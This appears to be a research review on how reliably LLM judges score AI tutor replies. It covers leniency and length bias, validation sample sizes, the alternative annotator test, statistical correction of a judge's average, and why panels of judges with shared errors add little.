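Some automatic judges give higher scores than humans do. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 20 maths and science teachers and an LLM judge used the same rubric to score learning activities out of 11. Three AI systems had written the activities: a single model, a chain of specialised models, and a group of models that discussed one another's drafts.

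| System | Teachers' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 9.55 | 10.2 |
| Chain of models | 9.05 | 10.1 |
| Models in discussion | 10.05 | 10.6 |

The judge ranked the systems in the same order as the teachers, but the gap between its highest and lowest average scores was 0.5 points, compared with 1 point for the teachers. It was most lenient, relative to the teachers, towards the chain of models, which they rated lowest. For the models in discussion, the judge's average score was within the teachers' margin of error.

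The judge also gave full marks for active learning to all 120 activities it scored, including some that the teachers didn't see. This was the only criterion on which the teachers' scores showed a statistically significant difference between the systems, and the judge's leniency hid it. However, the teachers are a weak standard because their agreement with one another was no better than chance.

The same thing happened with teaching videos. In *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), the judge could identify weak entries, but it gave all ten shortlisted systems scores close to the maximum of 5. It ranked the winner fourth, and the human audience ranked the judge's top two eighth and tenth. The judge's scores barely changed when the organisers ran it again, so random variation doesn't explain the mismatch.

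Other judges are harsher than humans. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) built tutors that teach ten African languages to English speakers. They had GPT-5.2 and native speakers score 100 samples on four criteria: following the learner's request, completeness of the teaching, linguistic and cultural accuracy, and coherence. The native speakers gave higher scores on most criteria. The gap was large for teaching completeness and accuracy, and smaller for coherence.

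Belay and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 underestimates teaching quality and cultural nuance in these languages. That is plausible for accuracy, since a native speaker can recognise a natural phrase that the model has rarely seen. But the native speakers may have scored teaching too generously, because people can speak a language without knowing how to teach it. The rubric gives its top score only to answers with a clear explanation, several examples and a practice task. A judge that applied this literally would mark down a short but useful answer.

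The scale also exaggerates small differences. It allows only scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which Belay and colleagues convert to percentages, so a one-step disagreement counts as 29 percentage points. They compare average scores and don't report how often GPT-5.2 and a native speaker gave the same reply the same score.

LLM judges may therefore not be lenient in general. GPT-5 also seemed harsh on mistake identification in MRBench, while gpt-oss-120b was slightly lenient on actionability in *EduFair-Bench*.

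A developer can easily recognise leniency by tabulating one rater's labels against the other's. When one rater is more lenient, nearly all the disagreements go in the same direction, on good and bad replies alike, and moving the cut-off between labels removes most of them. If disagreements go both ways, leniency can't be the main cause. With a reversed scale, which may explain the negative correlations in the first MRBench test, the judge scores the best replies too low and the worst too high.

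### Length, order and model family

Judges often prefer long replies, but not all of them do. *Judging the Judges* (the paper on judge bias, not the study of science materials with the same title) tested five models on pairs of replies, one of them padded with filler. A positive score means the model preferred the longer reply.

| Judge | Preference for the padded reply |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
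| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

So Llama and Claude would often pick different winners when one reply is padded. But GPT-4o and Claude favored the longer reply when the shorter one left out something important, so they weren't just choosing the shorter text.

Human judges also favour longer replies. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversation with AI models, found a length bias of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in human judges, so only the 4.4-point difference would make the two disagree. It also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 4.7% bias towards the reply in first position, which is small compared with the position bias of some weaker models described earlier.

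Evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, judges' preferences varied and didn't consistently favour their own family. A judge that prefers AI replies to human ones isn't necessarily biased. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared human and AI tutoring without knowing which was which, and most rated the AI higher on several aspects of teaching.

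No one appears to have run a controlled test that isolates any of these three biases on tutor replies. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* told its judge not to favour longer messages, but that precaution doesn't show the judge had the bias. Length and position bias matter less for tutoring data like MRBench, because the one-sentence limit on its AI replies leaves little room for padding, and a judge that labels one reply at a time can't prefer the first of two.

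Developers can test for order bias by swapping the two replies and seeing whether the judge changes its choice. They can test for length bias by adding filler that teaches nothing and seeing whether the score rises. Bias towards the judge's own model family is harder to test for, because a related tutor may deserve its high score. Developers would need to check whether the judge overrates that family's replies compared with human labels, and whether it does so more than judges from other families do.

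### Missing facts about the problem or the student

A judge has to find the student's mistake before it can decide whether the tutor found it. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which models graded handwritten maths. The models' agreement with expert educators (kappa) was 0.90 for arithmetic but only about 0.47 for drawings that illustrated a concept. A judge that misreads such a drawing could mark a tutor down for correctly pointing out the student's error.

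A 2025 pilot on Socratic dialogue, in which a tutor teaches mainly by asking questions, seems to show a similar weakness. In *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis had GPT-4o write six short dialogues, 90 turns in total, in which a tutor helped a student plan how to move a school's paper registers to a computer system. Twelve people and an automatic judge, Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash, answered the same questions about each dialogue.

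The judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly on whether the tutor's tone was encouraging (average kappa 0.97) and well on whether it gave clear guidance about the next step (0.83). They agreed much less on whether the tutor recognised a mistake (median kappa about 0.20) and whether it showed that it had noticed one (about 0.28). Pauzi and colleagues conclude that the judge handles clear, surface-level qualities better than subtle ones such as recognising errors.

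The figures rest on very little data. Each person seems to have answered each question six times, once per dialogue. If the judge's answer is Yes for half of the dialogues, a rater who differs from it once has a kappa of 0.67 instead of 1. Twelve raters would average 0.97 if eleven matched the judge every time and the other differed once.

The low agreement on mistakes may also have arisen because a plan for replacing paper registers has no answer key. Raters could disagree about whether the student had made a mistake at all, and they could answer "not applicable" if they thought there was none. Pauzi and colleagues don't report how well the twelve people agreed with one another, and five of the twelve were not familiar with the Socratic method. In *EduFair-Bench*, where the problems had correct answers and the rubric defined a mistake, the judge's agreement with humans on recognising mistakes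 was 0.94. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the question was unclear than that the judge can't recognise errors.

Judges may also lack facts about the student. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 27% of the classifier's disagreements with humans involved phrases whose meaning depended on the context. For example, "I don't understand" could express confusion or frustration, depending on what came before. The same tutor reply could be suitable in one case and tactless in the other.

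*TutorCaseBench* bases its 923 dialogues and their checklists on documented cases of students with learning or behavioural difficulties, so the judge doesn't have to guess from a few lines of conversation what suits a student.

GPT-5.2 may also have given harsh scores for the African languages because it lacked information. The judge prompt that Belay and colleagues print contains only the learner's question and the tutor's answer. It leaves out the dictionary entry on which the lesson was based, although the researchers had 194,000 such entries that native speakers had checked.

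Researchers can test whether a judge lacks information by supplying the missing fact and changing nothing else. If the judge's labels move closer to the human ones once it has the correct solution or a description of the student, it lacked information. If they don't, a vague criterion or the judge's reading of the reply is a more likely cause. The effect of missing information can be large. In the rerun by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4's success rate came close to GPT-5-mini's once it had the right context.

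### Do criteria written for each problem help?

Criteria written for a specific problem can give the judge the facts it needs and leave less room for interpretation. For example, the judge might check whether the tutor points out that the student left two groups out of the average, rather than use a general rubric about whether the guidance is useful.

*TUTORBENCH*, by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, is the largest test of this approach in tutoring. It contains 1,490 conversations in six high-school science, maths and computing subjects. For each conversation, subject experts wrote a model tutoring response and derived about ten pass-or-fail criteria from it, for a total of 15,220. Important criteria count five times as much as minor ones, and some criteria carry a penalty, for instance for revealing the final answer. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4, which matched human ratings best among the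 models tried.

To check the judge, Srinivasa and colleagues collected three human ratings for each of 2,475 criteria from 250 conversations. The judge agreed with a human expert 78% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (75% on average).

These figures don't correct for chance. If half of the ratings were passes, 78% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56, and the experts' 75% to 0.50. The experts disagreed on a quarter of the ratings even though the criteria were specific. Specific criteria can still require judgement, for example about whether an explanation is clear enough for a particular student.

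On the important criteria alone, the judge's F1 against the majority vote of the three experts was about 0.82. A judge that passed everything would score 0.67 if half of the criteria deserved a pass. The best single expert reached 0.91, but that is the highest score among many experts, and it may be higher because the expert's own vote counted towards the majority.

Agreement in TutorBench isn't clearly higher than in *EduFair-Bench*, which used one careful general rubric for all problems and whose judge reached an alpha of at least 0.79 on every dimension. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the three *EduFair-Bench* annotators had refined their rubric together in four workshops, while TutorBench used 69 experts and conversations that were difficult for leading models.

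Specific criteria can also penalise good teaching that the expert didn't think of. In one TutorBench example, a student needs a hint while calculating a mean and a standard deviation, and seems to have left two groups out of the mean. One important criterion requires the reply to explain why the last step of the calculation is a square root. A tutor who helps the student correct the mean first and leaves the square root for later fails this criterion. The judge and the human raters could agree on the fail, yet a teacher might still prefer that tutor's reply.

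ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to teach through back-and-forth conversation, scored 47% on TutorBench, compared with 55% for GPT-5 without study mode. Srinivasa and colleagues explain that study mode often gave only part of an answer and ended with a question, so it met fewer criteria. Even its complete answers were shorter and covered fewer points. They consider the benchmark poorly suited to partial replies and left study mode off the main leaderboard.

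A benchmark that counts the points a reply covers will favour long replies even if the judge has no length bias. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by using reference answers that cover only the next step, so a tutor doesn't lose marks for leaving later steps to the student.

Criteria written for each problem probably help when a judge lacks facts or when a general criterion is vague. They do little to correct a judge that is too lenient, and they can't settle which kind of teaching is best, because the expert who writes them has already made that choice. No one appears to have compared the two approaches directly by having the same judges and teachers score the same tutor replies both with a general rubric and with problem-specific criteria.

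## What can a small set of human ratings establish?

A hundred human ratings are enough to expose a bad judge but seldom enough to show that a judge can tell two similar tutors apart, because the uncertainty in a sample that small is larger than most differences between tutors. The value of a validation set (the replies that humans label to check a judge) also depends on who the raters were and how the researchers picked the replies.

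### Three validation sets and their raters

The original MRBench labels come from four people, two men and two women, who all had at least a postgraduate degree in computer science. Maurya and colleagues trained them with a written guide and spoken instructions. In a pilot, all four labelled the replies in the same eight conversations and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. They then split the 192 conversations, and a second annotator independently labelled 40 of them. Kappa on those 40 averaged 0.71.

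In the other 152 conversations, each label comes from one person, so when a judge disagrees with a label, we can't tell whether a second annotator would have agreed with the judge. Maurya and colleagues report only an average agreement of 0.71, so it could have been lower on a difficult dimension such as guidance.

The validation set in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* has fewer replies but more raters for each. Eight maths tutors with an average of 35 months' experience rated 40 replies from 0 to 10 on three qualities. Six of them rated each reply without knowing where it came from, and the researchers compared their average rating with GPT-4o's score.

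The table shows the reliability of the tutors' average rating in each of two batches of 20 replies. Reliability here means the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the average ratings that comes from real differences between replies.

| Quality | Reliability of the six tutors' average | Spearman's correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.82 and 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Caring | 0.81 and 0.78 | 0.79 |
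| Human-sounding | 0.64 and 0.58 | 0.53 |

Noise in the human ratings limits how high a judge's correlation with them can go. The limit is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a perfect judge would reach about 0.9 on usefulness and 0.8 on sounding human. GPT-4o's correlation on usefulness was 0.54, far below the limit. The tutors had a fairly stable shared view of which replies were useful, and GPT-4o ranked them differently. This disagreement is hard to see in the overall correlation of 0.71 because GPT-4o did so well on caring.

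Averaging six raters made the scores much more reliable. If the average has a reliability of 0.82, the reliability of a single rater is 0.82 / (6 − 5 × 0.82), or 0.43, by a standard formula. With only one rating per reply, more than half of the variation would have come from the rater or from chance. The sample of 40 replies is still small, so the 95% interval around the 0.54 is wide, from about 0.27 to 0.73.

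In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) had a single expert score 100 answers from 0 to 5 on how well each covered the teaching points in a reference answer. Their automatic judge gave the same score as the expert 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time, with a linearly weighted kappa of 0.655.

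These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to the expert's on the same 100 answers. A fair check would have needed answers that weren't used in the revisions.

A bigger problem is that language models wrote all 100 answers, half of them padded with filler and half short but incomplete. The researchers then used the judge to compare models with real teachers, whose answers averaged 2.9 out of 5, against 3.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. The validation set contained no teachers' answers, so it can't show whether the judge scores a teacher's hurried two-line reply as the expert would. Gemini's lead might be real, or the judge might be too strict with such replies.

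### Should teachers, students or trained lay raters set the standard?

Maurya and colleagues did not require their annotators to have taught. They argue that annotators needed only to understand middle-school maths and to judge a reply as a potential user, such as a student, would. This is reasonable for mistake identification and location, which mainly require knowing what the student got wrong. It is less convincing for actionability, because some of the students in MRBench were in elementary school, and an adult with a computer science degree may not notice that a hint would confuse a nine-year-old.

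Thomas and colleagues doubt that raters with little training can set the standard for qualities that need interpretation. They want experienced educators to be co-authors who help define those qualities as well as label examples. They also want papers to describe the raters, the rubric and the kinds of disagreement. They object to the common practice of having raters discuss disagreements until kappa reaches 0.8, because this can erase legitimate differences of opinion about teaching.

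However, teaching experience doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, 35 people with some teaching experience compared 210 pairs of short dialogues, one with a human tutor and one with an AI tutor. Five people judged each pair on engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness. Their agreement was low, even though they had read definitions of all four qualities.

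The four computer scientists agreed much better after their training. This may be partly because they applied a detailed rubric to single replies, while the teachers chose between whole dialogues on broad qualities. But the computer scientists' labels could still be wrong, because four people from the same field may share an idea of a good hint that most teachers would reject. Maurya and colleagues report no comparison with teachers' labels, so nobody knows how much the choice of raters affected MRBench. Having three teachers relabel 100 of its replies would give a first answer at little cost.

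The study of 210 pairs also shows that a judge can agree with teachers on which tutor is better overall but agree only weakly on individual pairs. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 compared the same dialogues as the teachers and also preferred the AI tutor on all four qualities. But their preference was far more one-sided, and their scores for individual pairs correlated only weakly with the teachers'. All three judges would have passed a check based only on which tutor won overall.

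Students know some things that teachers and lay raters can't observe, such as whether a hint made sense to them and whether they knew what to do next. They are less suited to judge whether the tutor should have held back the answer, since a student who wants to finish the homework may prefer a tutor that gives it away. So it would make sense to use different raters for different dimensions. Anyone who knows the maths can check whether a reply locates the mistake, several teachers should rate the guidance, and students could test whether the next step is clear.

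### How precise is a result from 100 replies?

Suppose a judge matches the human label on 85% of the replies in a validation set. If the replies are a random sample and independent, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Replies in the validation set | 95% interval around 85% agreement |
|---|---|
| 40 | 71% to 93% |
| 100 | 77% to 91% |
| 400 | 81% to 88% |
| 1,000 | 83% to 87% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many replies. With 100 replies, a developer can be fairly sure that the judge would match more than 70% of labels, but can't tell whether it would match 80% or 90%.

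Tutoring data usually contain less information than the number of replies suggests. MRBench has eight or nine replies to each conversation, and a judge that misunderstands the student's mistake may mislabel most of them. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the number of replies by

1 + (replies per conversation − 1) × correlation,

where the correlation measures how much a judge's errors cluster within conversations. If it is 0.2, which is only an assumption here, then 96 replies to 12 conversations are worth 96 / 2.4 = 40 independent ones. The interval is then 71% to 93%. For the same labelling effort, a developer learns more from one or two replies to each of many conversations.

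The figures for bad replies are even less certain. In the competition's test set, 74% of replies are rated Yes for mistake identification, so a random sample of 100 would include about 26 that are not. If the judge catches 13 of those 26, its detection rate is 50%, with an interval from 32% to 68%. Overall agreement may look respectable even though the detection rate, which the developer needs most, is still very uncertain.

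One remedy is to label more of the replies that the judge failed, since these are more likely to be bad. The developer must then weight the results to match the judge's failure rate across all replies. If the judge failed 20% of all replies but half of the labelled ones, the failed replies should count for only 20% of any average.

A perfect result on a few cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. The annotators agreed on all 22 of Petukhova and Kochmar's wide-gap pairs, but they would have about a 6% chance of doing so even if they disagreed on 12% of such pairs in the long run.

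When developers compare two judges on the same replies, only the replies where exactly one judge matches the human label help show which judge is better. Say judge A matches 85 of 100 human labels and judge B matches 78. If only A matched on 11 replies and only B matched on 4, the seven-point lead comes from those 15 replies. Two equally good judges would split 15 replies at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

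### Why a judge can agree with a majority better than humans agree with each other

Researchers often report that a judge's kappa with the human majority is higher than the kappa between two humans, as with the 200 human-rated dialogues in *MisconceptDialogue*. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a human rater, because a majority vote removes many of the individual raters' errors.

Suppose half of all replies deserve a Yes and half a No, and three raters each give the right label 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of replies. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is 0.49. The majority label is right on 94% of replies.

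| How often the judge is right | Kappa with the majority of three |
|---|---|
| 78% | 0.49 |
| 85% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.79 |

A judge exactly as accurate as each rater has an agreement of 0.61 with the raters' majority, compared with 0.49 between two raters. Even a judge that is right only 78% of the time, less often than any rater, agrees with the majority as well as the raters agree with one another.

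Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this kind in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*. Three people sorted 100 comments on university students' essays into seven types, such as praise, pointing out a mistake or asking for more detail. Kappa was 0.68 to 0.72 between pairs of raters and 0.77 between Gemini and the raters' majority label. A difference this small doesn't show that Gemini was more accurate than the raters, because an equally accurate judge should also agree more with the majority than with a single rater.

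The calculation assumes that raters err independently. If a confusing reply misleads all three raters in the same way, the vote can't correct them. Voting also helps less when there are three labels, because the raters may each choose a different one. Almousa and colleagues settled such cases with fixed rules about which type of comment took priority.

### The alternative annotator test

It is fairer to test whether the judge matches the other raters as well as a human rater does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. It requires at least three human raters who label the same random sample, and the authors suggest 50 to 100 items.

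The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each reply, it counts how many of the remaining raters agree with the judge and how many agree with the left-out rater, then compares the two counts. Suppose three teachers label a hint Yes, Yes and No, and the judge labels it Yes. With the third teacher left out, the judge matches both of the others and the third teacher matches neither, so the judge does better. With the first teacher left out, the judge and that teacher each match one of the other two, and a tie counts in favour of both.

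The judge's share is the percentage of replies on which it did at least as well as the left-out rater, and the rater's share is the reverse. The judge beats that rater if

judge's share > rater's share − margin

by more than chance would explain. To pass the test, it has to beat at least half of the raters, which means two out of three. Because the test repeats the comparison for every rater, it also applies a correction that makes lucky wins less likely.

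The margin accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 if the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.2 if they are experts. A judge can therefore replace an expensive teacher more easily than it can replace an untrained rater. That may make economic sense, but it is an odd rule for tutoring, where the check is done because the teacher's judgement matters.

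The margin can decide the result. Suppose a judge does better than a left-out teacher on 12 of 100 replies, worse on 17, and equally well on 71. The judge then does at least as well as the teacher on 83% of replies, and the teacher does at least as well as the judge on 88%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge has to exceed 68% and wins clearly (p = 0.003). With a margin of 0.1, it has to exceed 78%, and 83% is not convincingly above that (p = 0.18).

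Almousa and colleagues ran into this problem with their 100 comments. With margins of 0.15 and 0.2, every model passed in every setting, including a small Llama model that matched the majority only 55% of the time. When they switched to 0.1, only Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo passed, each by beating two of the three raters. The stricter margin was a sensible choice, but they made it after seeing the results. A developer should fix the margin beforehand, because one who wants a judge to pass could just as easily loosen it.

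They also checked whether Gemini's labels would lead to the same findings as human labels on a larger set of about 400 comments. The two sets of labels matched very closely on changes between drafts. Praise rose from 25% of comments on first drafts to 78% on final drafts according to the human labels, and from 24% to 78% according to Gemini's.

Gemini's labels matched the human labels less well when comparing stronger and weaker students, although Almousa and colleagues emphasise that the trends had the same direction. In the human labels, weaker students received more comments about mistakes than stronger students (23% against 16%), but Gemini's labels showed almost no difference (16% against 15%). The gap in praise was 16 points in Gemini's labels and 6 in the human labels. Some of this could be chance, since the human percentages for stronger students appear to come from only about 55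 comments. Still, a judge that has passed the test can be wrong about the difference between two groups, which is also what a comparison of two tutors measures.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) used the test in a study of 116 middle-school students. GPT-4o scored the students' written science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Human raters first scored a random tenth of the answers, and the researchers set the criteria for GPT-4o in advance. GPT-4o beat every left-out rater. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74 among the humans and 0.75 with GPT-4o included.

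Neither study used the test on tutor replies, and no one appears to have published such a result. Two raters labelled each reply in part of MRBench, but the test needs more than two. Six of the competition's organisers all labelled the same 83 replies, which would be enough if their individual labels are available.

A judge would need a separate result for each dimension. In one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, raters scored ten aspects of the emotional support that language models gave to young people. Every judge passed the test for sensitivity, and every judge failed it for the same four other aspects. A tutoring judge could similarly pass for tone and fail for guidance.

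A pass means that the judge can stand in for one of these particular raters, not that the raters were right about teaching. Calderon and colleagues prove that when labels are categories such as Yes and No, a judge gets the best possible score by always predicting the label that most raters gave each item. If two of three teachers think a hint gives away too much and the third has good reasons to disagree, the judge still scores higher by agreeing with the two.

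Schools may also find it hard to get three teachers to label the same 100 replies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per reply, but different people can label different replies. The test draws three human labels for each reply, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the replies. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement can fall by at most 0.04.

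In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with each model's best prompt. The 47% may be partly due to luck, because each model had several chances to pass.

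A judge could fail the test even when humans agreed closely. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among humans was 0.90, but it dropped to 0.61 or lower when a judge using the standard prompt supplied one label in three. The test is meaningless when human agreement is below 0.1, because even random labels can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2. That threshold is low for a tutoring metric, since raters who barely agree give a judge very little to match.

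### Correcting a judge's average

A judge that is too inaccurate to replace a teacher can still help estimate a tutor's average score. If a small sample of human ratings shows how often the judge makes each kind of error, the developer can correct the estimate for those errors.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a tutor's replies for guidance. Its sensitivity is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, with human labels deciding which replies are good. The judge passes most good replies and some bad ones, so

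judge's pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the corrected rate is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. Lowering the specificity to 0.50 reduces the corrected rate to 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%. A specificity this low is realistic, as LoMTL matched about 59% of the human No labels.

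Specificity is estimated only from the bad replies, and a small sample has few of them. If 27 of 100 labelled replies are bad and the judge marks 16 of them as bad, its specificity is 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.75. The corrected pass rate could then be anywhere from 58% to 79%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. On average, the correction removes the bias caused by the judge's leniency, but it also makes the estimate less precise.

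Correcting for the judge's errors can also change which tutor ranks first. Suppose the judge passes 80% of tutor A's replies and 78% of tutor B's. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60 for both, the corrected rates are 73% and 69%, so A stays ahead. But B's bad replies may be easier to recognise. If the judge's specificity is 0.75 on B's replies, B's corrected rate is 76% and B ranks above A. Developers therefore need human labels for both tutors and can't safely reuse error rates measured on an older tutor.

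Prediction-powered inference, a method that statisticians introduced in 2023, corrects the average more directly. The judge scores all the replies, and humans label a random sample of them. The estimate is

judge's average on all replies + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample.

For example, a judge passes 80% of 2,000 replies. Humans label another 200 replies from the same tutor, chosen at random, and pass 146 of them, while the judge passes 161. The judge passes 15 more than the humans do, or 7.5 percentage points, and subtracting this from 80% gives an estimated human pass rate of 72.5%.

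The sample also gives a margin of error for this estimate. If the judge wrongly passed 22 of the 200 replies and wrongly failed 7, the 95% interval is about 5.5 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 73%, with an interval of 6.2 points either way. The judge's 2,000 scores therefore improve precision about as much as 54 extra human labels would. If the judge had made 10 errors instead of 29, the interval would narrow to 3.6 points either way. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 570 human labels.

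This correction works on average even for a poor judge, because the human sample measures the judge's bias directly, but a poor judge makes the interval wider. The sample must be random. If the researchers choose unusually clear conversations for the humans to label, they will underestimate the judge's errors on the rest. The corrected average also keeps any mistake that the human raters share.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish such corrections from their own test, which checks whether a judge can replace a human rater. The correction is usually more relevant for comparing two versions of a tutor, because the aim is to estimate a difference in quality. But with 200 human labels for each version in the first example, the estimated difference would still be uncertain by nearly 8 points either way, so a two-point improvement would be far too small to detect. Having both versions reply to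 the same students may reduce the uncertainty, since hard conversations then affect both averages.

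## Does using several judges make the scores more reliable?

Using several judges makes scores more reliable only if the judges make different errors. Language models often make the same errors, and in most of the tests described below, a panel of models did about as well as its best member, or worse. A panel can still protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best from relying on a poor one, and disagreements among its members help show which replies a human should check.

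### What repeating and combining judges can remove

Part of a judge's error is random, so the same model can score the same reply differently on different runs. Another part is bias specific to that model, such as overrating replies from models in its own family. The rest is error that every model on the panel makes, such as giving the tutor credit for a question it answers itself.

Repeating one judge averages out only the random variation. Combining different models also reduces the biases peculiar to each, but no amount of averaging removes a shared error. If these parts are independent, and m models each score a reply k times, then

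typical squared error = shared² + model² / m + random² / (m × k).

Suppose a score's error has three independent parts, each typically 0.5 points on a five-point scale: one shared by all models, one specific to each model, and one that varies between runs. A single score is then off by about 0.87 points. Averaging nine runs of one model lowers this to 0.73, and averaging one run from each of nine models lowers it to 0.55. Adding more models can't lower it below 0.5, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they all share.

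When a judge gives Yes or No labels, taking the majority of repeated runs moves the result towards the judge's most frequent answer. If a judge labels a particular reply correctly in 70% of runs, the majority of three runs is correct 78% of the time. If it labels the reply correctly in only 30% of runs, the majority is correct 22% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

The accuracy of a majority vote among different models depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of replies. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of replies and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If they are always wrong on the same replies, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single judge.

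| Errors of the three judges | Majority is right | Judges split | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 48% | 0.8% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 85.9% | 29% | 8.3% |
| Always shared | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The middle row assumes that the judges all give the same score on 39% of replies and score the rest independently. The 39% figure comes from a study of real judges, described below.

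A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 replies, and exactly one other judge shares each error. The 60 errors then fall on 30 replies, so the majority is right on only 70, while each judge alone is right on 80. Weak judges can outvote a good one, too. If a judge that is right 90% of the time votes with two independent judges that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time.

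### A consistent judge can be wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 replies from 0 to 100. Each model scored every reply three times, and nine people independently scored the same replies.

LLaMA gave 97.3% of replies the same score all three times, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. Noisy human ratings can't explain this, because the average correlation between two people was 0.97.

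LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points higher than the human ones, and Qwen's almost 10 points higher, so the average of the two judges would still be about 16 points above the human scores. The judges also agreed more with each other (0.53) than with the humans.

A small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote the replies in response to general questions about facts, maths, reasoning and writing, not as tutoring. Newer judges may match humans much better on such replies, so the correlations don't show how well a current model scores tutoring. The study still shows that stable scores are not evidence of correct scores.

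### How often do different models make the same error?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences on how one sentence relates to the other, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Each pair had labels from 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39.

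The formula that adjusts for several replies to one conversation also applies to judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Choosing models from different companies helped little. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

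The panel did beat its average judge, which was right on about 67.5% of the pairs. That matters to a developer without human labels, who can't tell which judge is best.

Student essays show a similar pattern. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open models scored 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The models' scores fell between 2 and 4 97% of the time, compared with 85% for human scores. On 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two or more points. Most of these were long essays that the models scored too low.

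In Rangel and Davalos's study of essay scoring, adding models lowered agreement with the human scores. The best single model had a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for the median score of the best three models, 0.58 for the best five and 0.54 for 17. When they used 100 human-scored essays to adjust the average of the best three models and account for essay length, kappa rose to 0.76 on the remaining essays. Length would probably help less with one-sentence tutor replies, but the result suggests collecting human scores before adding more judges.

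*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often four judges were all wrong at once. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On essays by English learners, all four missed the human label in 64% of ratings. Gemini alone matched about 30% of the labels, but the median of the three LLMs matched only 17%. Humans put 36% of ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there.

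Some of these misses are marginal, because nearly half of the human labels were averages that fell halfway between two scores, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. The error isn't inevitable on this task, since Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, matched 47% of the labels. With Decider added to a panel of the three LLMs, the panel's median was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any dataset.

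The best available evidence on tutor replies comes from a test by Petukhova and Kochmar. If their three prompted models had made independent errors, a majority vote would have matched about 72% of human preferences. Combining the models matched only 67%, one point more than the best single model. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that these models also make many of the same errors when judging tutoring.

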